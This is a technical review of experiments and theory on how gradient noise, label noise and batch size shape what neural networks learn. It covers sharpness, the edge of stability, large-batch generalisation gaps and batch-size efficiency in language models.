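If noise suppresses weak components, it might also change which ones a network learns first. Corlouer and colleagues tested this in deep linear networks with small initial weights, where training passes from one saddle point to the next. The loss stays level near each saddle, then drops when the network learns another component and its rank rises by one. In a two-layer network under gradient flow, a component's strength w approaches its target s according to

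dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

Early growth is exponential at a rate of 2s, so the network learns the strongest components first.

In the main experiments, the target matrix had three components with strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. Training used a batch size of one, a step size of 0.005 and new data at every step. SGD learned the components in the same order as GD but usually more slowly. The order also stayed the same in a six-layer network with five components.

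The noise along each component peaked before the network had fully learned that component. In theory, without label noise, the peak comes when the component reaches half its final strength in a two-layer network and 60% in a four-layer one. With label noise of variance 0.1, the theory predicts that a learned component of strength 1 in a two-layer network fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

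The SDE learned the components in the same order as SGD, but not at the same speed. In one comparison it learned them all in about 30 units of time, while SGD took about 200. The theory also assumes that the layers stay balanced and that the components do not interact. These assumptions were only roughly true while the network was learning a new component.

These results do not contradict stochastic collapse, because the noise was far too weak to cause it. For a single pair of weights at this step size and batch size, a component of strength 0.4 would collapse only if the variance of xy were above 160, but the variance along that component was 0.32. Weak noise can therefore change the speed of learning without changing the order in which components are learned, while stronger noise can prevent a two-layer network from learning some components.

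### Pruning or underfitting

Noise removes weights according to the mean and variance of their gradients, which do not reveal whether a pattern will recur in new data. Consider two inputs for which xy has a variance of 4. One has a true average of 0.1. The other is irrelevant, but in a training set of 10,000 examples its average will typically be about 0.02 by chance. In the model f = w²x with a step size of 0.05, the threshold is 0.2/B:

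| Batch size | Threshold | Useful input (0.1) | Chance correlation (0.02) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | removed | removed | underfitting |
| 4 | 0.05 | kept | removed | useful pruning |
| 32 | 0.006 | kept | kept | room to overfit |

Noise shrinks the useful coefficient even with a batch size of four, so training must still end with a smaller step size to restore the coefficient to its full value.

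Gradient noise does not necessarily drive a weight to zero just because its input is rare. If an input appears in 1% of examples and xy is 1 each time, its mean is 0.01 and its variance is also about 0.01. With a batch of one, the threshold is 0.0005, well below the mean, so the weight grows. Noise is more likely to drive a weight to zero when its input is always present but often points to the wrong answer, even if that input's average correlation with the label is ten times as large.

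Collapse can also remove too many weights from a model designed to be sparse. Ziyin and colleagues used SGD to solve a Lasso problem with 200 coefficients, half of them zero in the correct solution. SGD found that solution with small steps, but with large steps it set too many coefficients to zero, because the sparser solutions were saddle points that attracted it.

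## Experiments that add noise to neural network training

In small models, noise can lead training to a better solution or erase a weight the model needs. Larger networks are too complicated to solve exactly, so researchers train them with and without added noise and compare the results. Most of these experiments use image classifiers and measure accuracy on new photographs.

### Label noise and Gaussian noise in the same network

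Large batches average away most minibatch noise, and HaoChen and colleagues tested whether added noise could replace it. They trained VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, on CIFAR-100 with batches of 26 or 256 images. Every run took 410,550 steps from an initial step size of 0.004. The small-batch model predicted much better, even though it processed each image only about 210 times, compared with about 2,100 times in the large-batch runs.

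They then added two kinds of noise to large-batch training:

- **Label noise.** At each step, they replaced each label with a random one with probability 0.1. They also added a little Gaussian noise to the gradient with respect to the network's outputs, which imitates label noise in regression.
- **Gaussian noise.** After each step, they added independent random numbers to all the weights and tuned the size of this noise for the best result.

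Label noise improved accuracy by about 15 points and matched the small-batch run, while Gaussian noise gained only about 2 points. (The paper's appendix puts the final gap between the two kinds of noise at about 13 points.)

The comparison between label noise and Gaussian noise was not quite even. The researchers cut the step size tenfold twice during training, and each time they also halved the flip probability and the output noise. By the end, label noise moved the weights roughly 200 times less per step than at the start, so the network could settle. The paper describes no such schedule for the Gaussian noise. If its size stayed constant, it kept disturbing the weights just as much until the end, which may have limited its benefit.

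The result also applies only to Gaussian noise that accumulates from step to step. Suppose that each step instead removes the previous random shift before adding a new one. If z stands for the weights without the current shift, the update is

z′ = z − η∇L(z + shift)

which is perturbed GD. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that this kind of noise penalises the Hessian trace. The VGG19 experiment doesn't test it.

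### Escaping solutions that predict badly

Damian and colleagues started from networks that already fitted their training data but predicted poorly on new data. If label noise moves weights along a valley of solutions, it should be able to improve these networks' predictions. The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or weight decay, and had two starting points.

One set of weights came from 2,000 steps of full-batch GD and had a test accuracy of 76%. The researchers deliberately made the other set bad. They copied every training image ten times, blanked out a tenth of the pixels, gave each copy a random label and trained the network to memorise all 500,000 copies. They then trained it on the correct dataset for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), after which it fitted the training labels but had a test accuracy of only 48%.

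From each start, the researchers trained for another 1,000 epochs with a batch size of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2. They repeated each run with three random seeds. The 76% network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the 48% network came within one point of it. The estimated Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose, and larger step sizes strengthened the effect. Momentum also improved results, which the researchers attribute to the stronger regularisation their theory predicts.

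Both starting networks had already trained with label smoothing. The researchers chose the fixed label mixture to match the average effect of the random flips, so switching to flips left the average loss unchanged. The 48% network had trained with both smoothed labels and minibatch noise for its 1,000 epochs on the correct dataset, and these were not enough for it to recover, at least at the step size of 0.01 used in that phase.

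A difficulty remains because the researchers varied the step size in the later runs. Damian and colleagues argue that minibatch SGD would stay at these starting points. But training only approaches the exact minimum, and Wu and colleagues found that switching from full-batch GD to SGD can be enough to drive a model out of a sharp one. The 76% network went through the same switch. To rule out the switch as the explanation, one would continue training with smoothed labels and minibatches at each of the later step sizes.

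Damian and colleagues estimated the falling trace from the strength of the gradient noise because their regulariser was too difficult to compute directly. In theory, the estimate agrees with the trace when the network's outputs match the smoothed labels. Otherwise, the estimate also depends on how well the network fits the labels.

A fall in the trace can also come from a change that leaves the predictions alone. ResNet-18 contains normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer leaves the output essentially unchanged but cuts those weights' contribution to the trace to a quarter. For the same reason, the gradient g is at right angles to these weights, and each step of SGD without momentum gives

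new squared length = old squared length + η²‖g‖²

Label noise keeps g from vanishing, and without weight decay nothing shrinks the weights after they grow. Some of the measured flattening may therefore reflect a larger weight norm. Holding the norm of these weights constant would remove this effect.

Even if sharpness did fall, that would not by itself explain the higher accuracy, because both changed over the same 1,000 epochs and would correlate even if neither affected the other. A more direct test would start from the same 76% network, add an explicit penalty on the trace instead of label noise, and check whether accuracy rises by the same amount. Another would add label noise while holding the trace at its initial value. If accuracy still rose, the benefit would have to come from something other than a change in the trace.

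### Can label noise improve on ordinary SGD?

In both experiments so far, label noise brought a poor network up to roughly the level of minibatch SGD. Zhang and colleagues, whose theory is about how two-layer linear networks escape the lazy regime, tested whether label noise could do better than that. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with a step size of 0.1, without momentum or weight decay. At each step, they changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to a random other class. All three rates beat SGD with clean labels, and accuracy rose by about 1.5 points.

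Sampling error in the test set is unlikely to explain the gain. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 test images is about 0.3 percentage points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the paper's description of the experiment does not give the number of seeds. All three flip rates are compared with the same clean baseline, so an unusually low baseline result would make all three look better.

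Label noise also lowered the test loss, but this is weaker evidence because the loss penalises confident mistakes. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of images. One always gives its chosen class a probability of 80%, and the other 99.99%, with the rest spread evenly over the nine remaining classes. Their average losses are about 0.58 and 1.14. A network trained with 20% flips learns to be about 80% confident, so label noise can halve the test loss without improving accuracy.

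To test whether label noise produces sparser networks, Zhang and colleagues shrank the trained networks with Iterative Feature Merging, a pruning method that needs no retraining. At the same remaining size, the networks trained with label noise were more accurate. This fits the prediction of sparsity, but those networks were already more accurate before pruning, so only the extent to which the gap widened as the networks shrank is evidence for sparsity. Counting dead and duplicate neurons, as Chen and colleagues did for stochastic collapse, would test the prediction more directly.

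**Leaving the lazy regime.** Zhang and colleagues also compared networks with their linearised versions, which can only train lazily. They trained WideResNets, a family of wide image classifiers, on just 64 CIFAR-10 images because the calculation takes more compute as the dataset grows. Under full-batch GD with clean labels, the loss curves of the network and its linearised version were similar. With label noise, they were very different, and the network's first-layer weights shrank markedly.

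The loss curves alone do not establish that the network left the lazy regime, because the linearised model was trained without label noise, and noisy labels would change a linear model's loss curve too. A fair comparison would train the linearised model with the same noise. The shrinking first layer is better evidence, since the theory specifically predicts it.

Another experiment switched label noise on and off every 5,000 steps while training the two-layer linear network from the theory. The first-layer weights shrank only while the noise was on. The second-layer weights oscillated near zero with noise and were stable without it. The repeated switching is strong evidence that the noise caused the shrinkage, though only in a linear model. The same method would work in an image classifier.

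### Making the images noisier

According to the theory of Huang and colleagues, label flips should help most when the useful pattern in the input is weak. To test this, they trained VGG-16 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class. They separated each image into spatial frequencies, added Gaussian noise to the high frequencies and converted the result back into an image. Stronger noise lowered the data SNR by corrupting fine detail, but it didn't change the broad shapes, which low frequencies describe.

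The researchers trained with full-batch gradient descent for 5,000 steps, either with clean labels or with each label flipped with probability 0.2 at every step. Because every step used the full batch, the label flips were the only source of gradient noise. Flipping labels gave higher test accuracy at every level of image noise, and the advantage grew as that noise increased.

This agrees with the theory, but the experiment used only 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With all 50,000, n × SNR² would be 50 times as large at the same SNR, and the theory would predict less need for label flips. The comparison also used only one selection of images, so it does not show how much the advantage varies between selections.

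Huang and colleagues came closer to testing the mechanism with images of the digits 0 and 1. They left the digit in the middle clean and put strong Gaussian noise around the border. This let them measure separately how much the network learned from the digit and how much it memorised from the border. With 100 training images and a flip rate of 0.15, the ratio of memorisation to learning changed as the theory predicts. In a wider test, they varied the strength of both the digit and the noise and trained for 200,000 steps. Label flips raised test accuracy in every combination. They also helped on 100 noisy photographs of aeroplanes and cars.

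*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) applies the signal-noise data model to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In its experiments, extra training examples reduced the test loss substantially only when the data SNR was high enough. However, its appendix reports that the loss rose with stronger signals and fell with stronger noise, which contradicts the paper's theory. The experiments also varied the rate of flipped labels. The data are synthetic and far simpler than text.

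The experiments on photographs all used convolutional networks, so they do not show whether label noise would help a language model. It may help less there, because the next word is already unpredictable and the training text is too large to fit exactly.

### Separating random flips from softer labels

Suppose there are K classes and each label is flipped to a random other class with probability p. Averaged over the flips, the cross-entropy loss is exactly the loss for a smoothed label, which gives probability 1 − p to the correct class and p/(K − 1) to each of the others. This loss is lowest when the network's confidence in the correct class is 1 − p, so making the outputs ever larger doesn't keep lowering it.

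The flips also add random variation around this average, and the theorems about flat and sparse solutions concern that variation. The literature does not always separate the two. HaoChen and colleagues write "label noise (label smoothing)", and Damian and colleagues give the name "SGD with Label Smoothing" to an algorithm that flips labels at random. A complete experiment would train four versions of the same network:

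| Labels | No added noise | Added noise with mean zero |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary training | Label noise alone |
| Smoothed | Label smoothing | Random flips |

Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both compared ordinary training with training on randomly flipped labels, using photographs. Random flips both soften the labels and add randomness, so either could explain the gains. Adding a label-smoothing run to Huang et al.'s VGG-16 experiment would separate the two effects. Their theory implies that smoothing should do worse than random flips.

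HaoChen and colleagues recognised the problem and added Gaussian noise to the output gradients because its mean is zero. But they also kept the random labels, which supplied most of the noise. At the start of training, the Gaussian noise had a total variance of 0.01 across each example's outputs. Once the network's outputs match the smoothed labels, replacing 10% of labels at random contributes a variance of about 0.19. The experiment therefore combines a large smoothing effect with a small amount of separate noise.

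Damian and colleagues came closest to comparing label smoothing with random flips, because they smoothed the labels before introducing the flips. But they did not do a smoothing run with the same later step sizes and number of steps.

An experiment can also add label noise alone with cross-entropy loss. At each step, it would calculate the gradient for a randomly flipped label, subtract the gradient for the smoothed label, and add the difference to the clean gradient. This difference averages to zero whatever the weights are. Squared loss is a simpler option, because adding random noise to each target leaves the average gradient unchanged. All four versions should start from the same weights and use the same step sizes, with enough seeds to measure the variation between runs.

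Repeating the comparison with the usual training methods switched on would also help. Damian and colleagues omitted data augmentation and weight decay, while HaoChen and colleagues kept augmentation but switched off weight decay and batch normalisation. Omitting these methods makes the effect of noise easier to see, but it also leaves more room for improvement, so label noise may add less to a network already trained with augmentation and weight decay.

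### Gaussian noise on top of minibatch noise

DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for differentially private training, clips each example's gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed length if it is longer. It then sums the gradients in the batch, adds Gaussian noise, and divides by the batch size B. If the clipping length is 1 and the added noise has standard deviation σ for each weight, the noise in the average gradient has standard deviation σ/B for each weight.

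Reducing σ too far weakens the privacy guarantee very quickly, so developers rely on large batches to reduce σ/B. But an earlier study of DP-SGD on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, found that larger batches gave worse accuracy when σ/B and the number of steps were held constant. Either clipping or the loss of minibatch noise could have caused this.

To separate these explanations, Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus removed the clipping but kept the Gaussian noise in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024). They trained a residual network with 25 million weights and no normalisation layers on ImageNet. Every run took 72,000 steps with a step size of 0.5 and a σ/B of 0.0006, four times the value in the earlier private runs. Smaller batches still gave better accuracy despite the added noise, so the small-batch advantage does not require clipping.

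With 25 million weights, the Gaussian noise had a total length of about 0.0006 × 5,000 = 3, and with a batch of 128 it was longer than the minibatch gradient throughout training. The larger batches had less noise overall and processed more images in the same number of steps, but still did worse. Together with the VGG19 experiment, this result suggests that Gaussian noise is a poor replacement for minibatch noise but does not cancel its benefit.

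However, the Gaussian noise disturbs the network less than its length suggests, because most of it goes into flat directions, unlike minibatch noise. Sander and colleagues also kept a moving average of the weights over roughly the last 1,000 steps, which would cancel some of the random movement.

The fixed step size is another possible explanation. All the runs used 0.5, but larger batches usually work best with larger steps, so the large-batch runs might have improved with a step size tuned for them. The experiment without clipping also differs from private training in signal strength. Clipping limits the average gradient to a length of 1, whereas the unclipped gradients grew during training, which made the signal stronger relative to the added noise.

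Sander and colleagues also studied a diagonal linear network, the sparse-regression model in which minibatch noise acts like a smaller starting scale. They added Gaussian noise that multiplies each weight and shrinks as the loss falls. The effective starting scale for input k then becomes

α · exp(−2η(hₖ + σ²) × total loss)

where hₖ is the average square of the input and σ now sets the strength of this multiplicative noise. With hₖ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the added noise makes the exponent 25% larger for the same total loss. If minibatch noise alone reduces a starting scale of 0.1 to 0.037, the combination reduces it to about 0.029, which favours a sparser solution.

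The added noise also pushes the weights in directions that minibatch noise cannot, so training no longer finds the exact minimiser for that smaller scale. This error grows with σ. Even so, in simulations with Pesme and colleagues' set-up, noisy SGD at σ = 0.5 came closer to the true coefficients than ordinary SGD, on average over five runs.

This does not explain the ImageNet result, because the noise in private training does not multiply the weights or shrink as the loss falls. Sander and colleagues chose noise that shrinks with the loss because constant Gaussian noise would make the diagonal network diverge, but they acknowledge that shrinking noise would break the privacy guarantee.

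## Experiments that reduce or remove minibatch noise

If minibatch noise helps a network predict well, removing it should make predictions worse. The usual way to reduce it is to enlarge the batch, but this also means fewer updates per pass through the data and a different best step size. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs using averages over the batch, behaves differently too. Researchers have disagreed for a decade about which of these changes matters.

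### The large-batch gap

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks to recognise images or speech, each with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches of a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They continued training until the loss stopped improving. The networks fitted their training data about equally well with either batch size, but large batches lowered test accuracy in all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 points.

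The large-batch solutions were also much sharper. Hessian eigenvalues required too much computation, so Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a tiny box around each solution for the highest training loss. In a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the loss rose by roughly 0.09 inside the box after small-batch training and by about 9 after large-batch training. They concluded that minibatch noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima and that large batches produce too little noise to do this.

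In one experiment, researchers saved a network after each of 100 small-batch epochs and continued training from every saved copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs still ended at sharp solutions with poor accuracy, while later copies ended at flatter, more accurate ones. But on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs take about 19,500 updates with small batches and only 1,000 with large ones, so the later copies had received far more updates as well as more noise.

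### Training time and step size

*Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) attributed the gap to the number of updates. It compared batches of 4,096 images with batches of 128 (256 for the Wide ResNet) and added corrections to the large-batch training one at a time. The table gives accuracy on held-out images.

| Training | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | VGG, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
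|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 92.8% | 92.3% | 73.7% |
| Large batch, same settings | 86.1% | 84.1% | 68.2% |
| With a larger step size | 89.3% | 88.6% | 69.1% |
| Also normalising over small groups | 90.5% | 91.5% | 71.2% |
| Also with as many updates as the small batch | 93.1% | 93.0% | 73.6% |

The accuracy gap between small and large batches disappeared when Hoffer and colleagues increased the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size and trained for as many updates as before. However, this method also restores much of the noise that a larger batch removes. The random part of an update has covariance η²C/B, which the step-size rule leaves unchanged, so the weights undergo the same number of random moves of the same size. The average gradient moves them 5.7 times as far for a batch 32 times as large, so noise is weaker relative to signal. The experiment shows that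 large batches need not harm accuracy, but it doesn't show that noise is unnecessary.

The same caution applies to the linear scaling rule, which keeps the noise strength η/B fixed. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that ImageNet training with this rule and a gradual increase in step size at the start lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches worsen predictions on new data, using 168,160 trained models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and algorithm (*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, 2018). They attributed most of the disagreement in earlier work to differences in tuning and computing budgets.

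In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), Smith, Elsen and De found that large batches gave lower test accuracy even with a tuned step size and extra updates. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 updates at every batch size and tuned the step size for each. Test accuracy fell from 94.9% with a batch of 2,048 to 92.5% with a batch of 16,384, although the run with the larger batch processed eight times as many images. Large batches also reached lower training losses, so a failure to fit the training data cannot explain their lower test accuracy.

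Their explanation also suggests why other studies found no harm from larger batches. While the batch size B is small, the best step size η grows in proportion to it, so η/B stays constant and the noise strength hardly changes. A study that stays in this range may therefore see no effect of batch size. Once the step size reaches the stability limit set by the curvature of the loss, a larger batch can only lower η/B. In runs of 200 epochs with plain SGD, accuracy stayed level up to a batch size of about 512 and then declined.

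### Training with no minibatch noise

Even a batch of 16,384 leaves some noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed that noise entirely by computing every update from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
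| SGD with a batch of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full-batch GD, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also with a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the original 20-point gap came from problems with optimisation. The first full-batch run made only 300 updates, and large steps caused sudden spikes in the loss. Later runs trained for longer and clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 0.25, which limited how far a single update could move the weights. Their training loss was similar to SGD's, but their test error was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. Since the training losses were similar, the remaining two points cannot come from a failure to fit the training data.

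To close the remaining gap, Geiping and colleagues used the modified loss from the section on balance, which approximates the effect of SGD with finite steps. They divided the training images into fixed blocks and added a penalty of η/4 times the average squared length of the block gradients. That average has two parts:

average of ‖block gradient‖² = ‖∇L‖² + total variance between blocks

The second part is the size of the minibatch noise. Training with this penalty contains no noise, but it favours weights where minibatch noise would be small. Adding the same penalty to SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. One would expect this if SGD already has much the same preference.

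Random cropping and flipping still added fresh noise to the images in these runs. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%. SGD reached 84.32% with its default step size and 90.07% after retuning, which kept it about 0.9 points ahead. The researchers then made ten randomly altered copies of every image before training and kept them fixed. On this larger dataset, full-batch GD reached 95.11% with no randomness during training, and SGD reached 95.20%.

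The results show that a network can predict well on CIFAR-10 without noisy gradients. They do not establish whether noise improves predictions in ordinary training, because the penalty reproduces an effect of noise. Without the penalty, full-batch GD remained almost two points behind SGD. The full recipe took roughly twenty times as much computation as SGD, because it made ten times as many passes through the data and the penalty required a second gradient calculation for each block.

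One control separates the effect of minibatch noise from that of random sampling. When SGD used the same batches in the same order in every epoch, accuracy was 95.25%, slightly lower than with random sampling. The researchers attributed the drop to batch normalisation, because it almost vanished with a normalisation method that does not depend on the batch. Small batches can therefore have their effect without random sampling, as long as each batch gradient differs from the full gradient.

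The recipe worked on several other image classifiers, but it may not work on every problem. Geiping and colleagues cite theoretical work on constructed convex problems where SGD reaches a low test error far faster than full-batch GD.

### Repeated data and fresh data

All these experiments on photographs reused the same images many times, whereas large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) asked whether minibatch noise still helps in that setting. They trained three models at several batch sizes, both on a small, reused dataset and on a much larger supply of data.

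| Model | Repeated data | Fresh or nearly fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m | CIFAR-5m, with 5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | 128,000 ImageNet images | All of ImageNet, for ten augmented passes |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | About 100 million tokens (word fragments) of C4 web text | New C4 text at every step |

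With repeated data, large batches reduced the test loss faster at first but levelled off at a higher loss than small batches. With fresh data, larger batches had a lower loss at every step count, for both images and text. Each curve is an average of at least four runs.

Comparing models after the same number of steps means that those with larger batches have trained on much more data. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-2-small trained on batches of 64 or 512 text sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. After 4,800 steps, it had trained on about 0.6 billion tokens with the smaller batch and about 5 billion with the larger one. When Vyas and colleagues compared the CIFAR-5m runs after equal numbers of images, larger batches did worse. The fresh-data result therefore shows that any benefit from noise was too small to outweigh the harm from less accurate gradients, but it doesn't show that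 small batches waste data or computing power.

The language experiments also used the same step size for every batch size. Tuning the step size for each batch size might remove some of the small-batch advantage on repeated text, as it did in the earlier experiments on photographs.

Weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even with fresh data, where the model never repeats an example and so has little opportunity to memorise. A preference for some solutions over others can therefore still help in a single pass, although minibatch noise did not produce a useful preference in these experiments.

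### Switching the batch size during training

A large-batch model could have a lower loss because it follows a different path to a better solution, or because it moves faster along the same path. To distinguish these possibilities, Vyas and colleagues changed the batch size partway through training on fresh data.

In one experiment, GPT-2-small trained with a batch size of 64 for 2,880 steps before the batch size was increased to 512. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as a model trained with a batch size of 512 from the start, but delayed by some number of steps. When the batch size was instead reduced from 512 to 64, the loss jumped and then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve. ResNet-18 behaved similarly on CIFAR-5m.

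Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also measured the total variation distance between their outputs, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities. If one model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two classes and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. Soon after the increase in batch size, the switched model was about as close to a large-batch model with the same loss as two independently trained large-batch models were to each other. The result also held on CIFAR-5m when all the runs began from the same weights.

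Vyas and colleagues call this shared route the "golden path". They think noise in single-pass training changes how fast a model moves along it and how much the model fluctuates, but not which function it approaches. They do not extend this claim to training on repeated data, where small and large batches lead to different solutions.

The test compares predictions, so it reveals little about the weights. For example, it would not detect the drift towards balance in the two-weight model. The paper also notes that the simplest version of the golden path fails for the weights. The findings are therefore compatible with theories in which noise balances or flattens a network, as long as the change does not affect its predictions. The language runs were also short, and a few thousand steps may be too few for the slow drift in those theories to appear. The language model was also tiny by the standards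 of 2026.

### How batch size limits sharpness

The step size η partly determines, during training, the sharpness that Keskar and colleagues measured. Under full-batch GD, the largest Hessian eigenvalue usually rises to about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly, a regime called the edge of stability. With small batches, the eigenvalue stops rising before it reaches 2/η, so something other than a limit on the full-batch Hessian must stop it.

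Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that SGD holds near 2/η. They call it Batch Sharpness:

Batch Sharpness = average of g_BᵀH_B g_B / average of ‖g_B‖²

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one random batch. The ratio measures how strongly each batch's own loss curves along the step that the batch produces.

Batch Sharpness can exceed the sharpness of the full loss. Suppose there are two weights and two equally likely batches, with losses 10w₁² and 10w₂². Each batch has curvature 20 along its own gradient, so Batch Sharpness is 20. The full loss is the average, 5w₁² + 5w₂², and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 10. SGD becomes unstable once the step size exceeds 0.1, because each step then increases the loss on the batch it uses, while full-batch GD is stable up to 0.2.

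In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near it across a range of batch and step sizes. The largest eigenvalue of the full-batch Hessian settled lower, and smaller batches lowered it further. Once Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the step size or reducing the batch size partway through training caused a spike in the loss, even though the full-batch eigenvalue was below the stability limit both before and after the change. The same changes caused no spike when made earlier in training. After a spike, Batch Sharpness returned to the limit and the full-batch eigenvalue settled at a lower value.

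This is strong evidence that batch-level curvature limits SGD in these networks. It supports the general idea behind the stability theory of flat minima, but here the limit applies long before the loss reaches zero. The experiments used image data and mostly constant step sizes, without momentum or Adam, so they do not establish the same limit for language models. They also do not test whether the lower sharpness improves predictions.

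### The size of the sharpness gap

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offer a formula for how far SGD's full-batch sharpness stays below 2/η. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the steepest direction and y the sharpness minus 2/η. Near the limit, their simplified equations are

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

average change in y = η(α − ½βx²)

where ζ is the gradient noise along the steepest direction, with variance σ². The number α measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness. The term ½βx² lowers it again for the same reason that jitter across a valley pushes weights towards its wider parts.

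For the sharpness to stay level, the average of x² must equal 2α/β. Without noise, the oscillation in x keeps its size when y is zero. Noise adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step, so the oscillation can stay the same size only if the first term shrinks it. That requires a negative y:

(1 − (1 + ηy)²) × 2α/β = η²σ²

When the gap is small, this gives

sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

The noise variance σ² is proportional to 1/B for a fixed set of weights, so halving the batch should roughly double the gap.

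Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of about 208 under full-batch GD and 191 under SGD with a batch size of 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 and 131, respectively. In the fully connected network, the sharpness gap between GD and SGD shrank in proportion to B^(−1.27), where B is the batch size, instead of the predicted B^(−1).

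The small-gap formula is less reliable for the convolutional network. A sharpness of 131 is 69 below 2/η, but at the noise level needed for that gap, the small-gap formula predicts a gap of only about 45. The researchers also found that the absolute prediction was sensitive to how they measured α, so their main test compares relative gaps across batch sizes.

Andreyev and Beneventano found no universal power law for the gap. They may disagree with Liao and colleagues partly because they measured the gap from 2/η, whereas Liao and colleagues measured it from the sharpness that GD reached. In the fully connected network, a batch of 1,000 gave a sharpness of 207.4, which is 0.4 below GD's but 7.4 above 2/η. The same data can therefore fit a power law under one definition and not under the other.

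The two papers also differ on the mechanism. The formula depends only on the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction, so Gaussian noise with the same variance in that direction should also lower the sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano report that injected Gaussian noise did not lower it, and conclude that differences between the batch Hessians are essential. But the Gaussian noise they describe was either equally strong in every direction or kept only the diagonal of SGD's covariance matrix. Both kinds can have much less variance along the steepest direction than SGD's noise does. A fair test would match the variance in that direction.

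### Batch size and efficiency in language models

Developers of language models have a reason to care about minibatch noise even if it has no effect on the final model. Noise determines how much progress a step makes. If C is the noise covariance for a single example, the expected fall in the loss after one step is approximately

η‖∇L‖² − ½η²(∇LᵀH∇L + tr(HC)/B)

Choosing the best η for each batch size gives

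fall in loss = (fall with no noise) / (1 + K/B), where K = tr(HC) / ∇LᵀH∇L

K is a version of the gradient noise scale from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. If the curvature is the same in every direction, K is the batch size at which the gradient SNR equals 1. It is an estimate of the critical batch size, beyond which increasing the batch size saves few steps.

If K stays constant, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is proportional to 1 + K/B, and the number of examples to B + K. For K = 1,000, the trade-off is:

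| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

This calculation contains no implicit bias, yet large batches do better for a given number of steps and small batches do better for a given number of examples. Vyas and colleagues found the same two orderings with fresh images, so neither ordering is evidence that noise leads to a better or worse solution. Their comparison of predictions at equal loss is more informative.

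K should usually grow during language-model training. The average gradient shrinks as the model improves, but the next word remains partly unpredictable, so single-example gradients stay large. A batch size that is inefficiently large at the start may therefore be efficient later.

Gradient accumulation imitates a larger batch on limited hardware by adding up gradients from several small batches before making one update. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) argues that this is wasteful. The formula above leads to the same conclusion when a single device processes the batches one after another, because accumulation then raises the number of examples needed without saving time on each one. With many devices working in parallel, a larger batch can still shorten training.

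In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, the "critical batch size" is the batch size at which sharpness under SGD approaches its value under full-batch GD. This threshold need not equal K, so a developer could choose an efficient batch size and still change the model's sharpness.

Batch size may affect a model's predictions more when text is scarce and training has to repeat it. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a small batch may be worthwhile in that case, even if it leaves some of the hardware idle.

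## Whether flatter or more balanced solutions generalise better

In the two-weight model f = uwx, moving from (u, w) = (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) makes the model flatter and more balanced but cannot improve its predictions, because both solutions compute f = x.

If a model already fits its data, noise can improve its predictions only if the zero-loss solutions include different functions. Suppose a linear model has one training example, with inputs (1, 1) and label 1. The coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit it, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1 and 0. Which prediction is right depends on the process that produced the data, so flatness helps only if the flatter function tends to be the true one.

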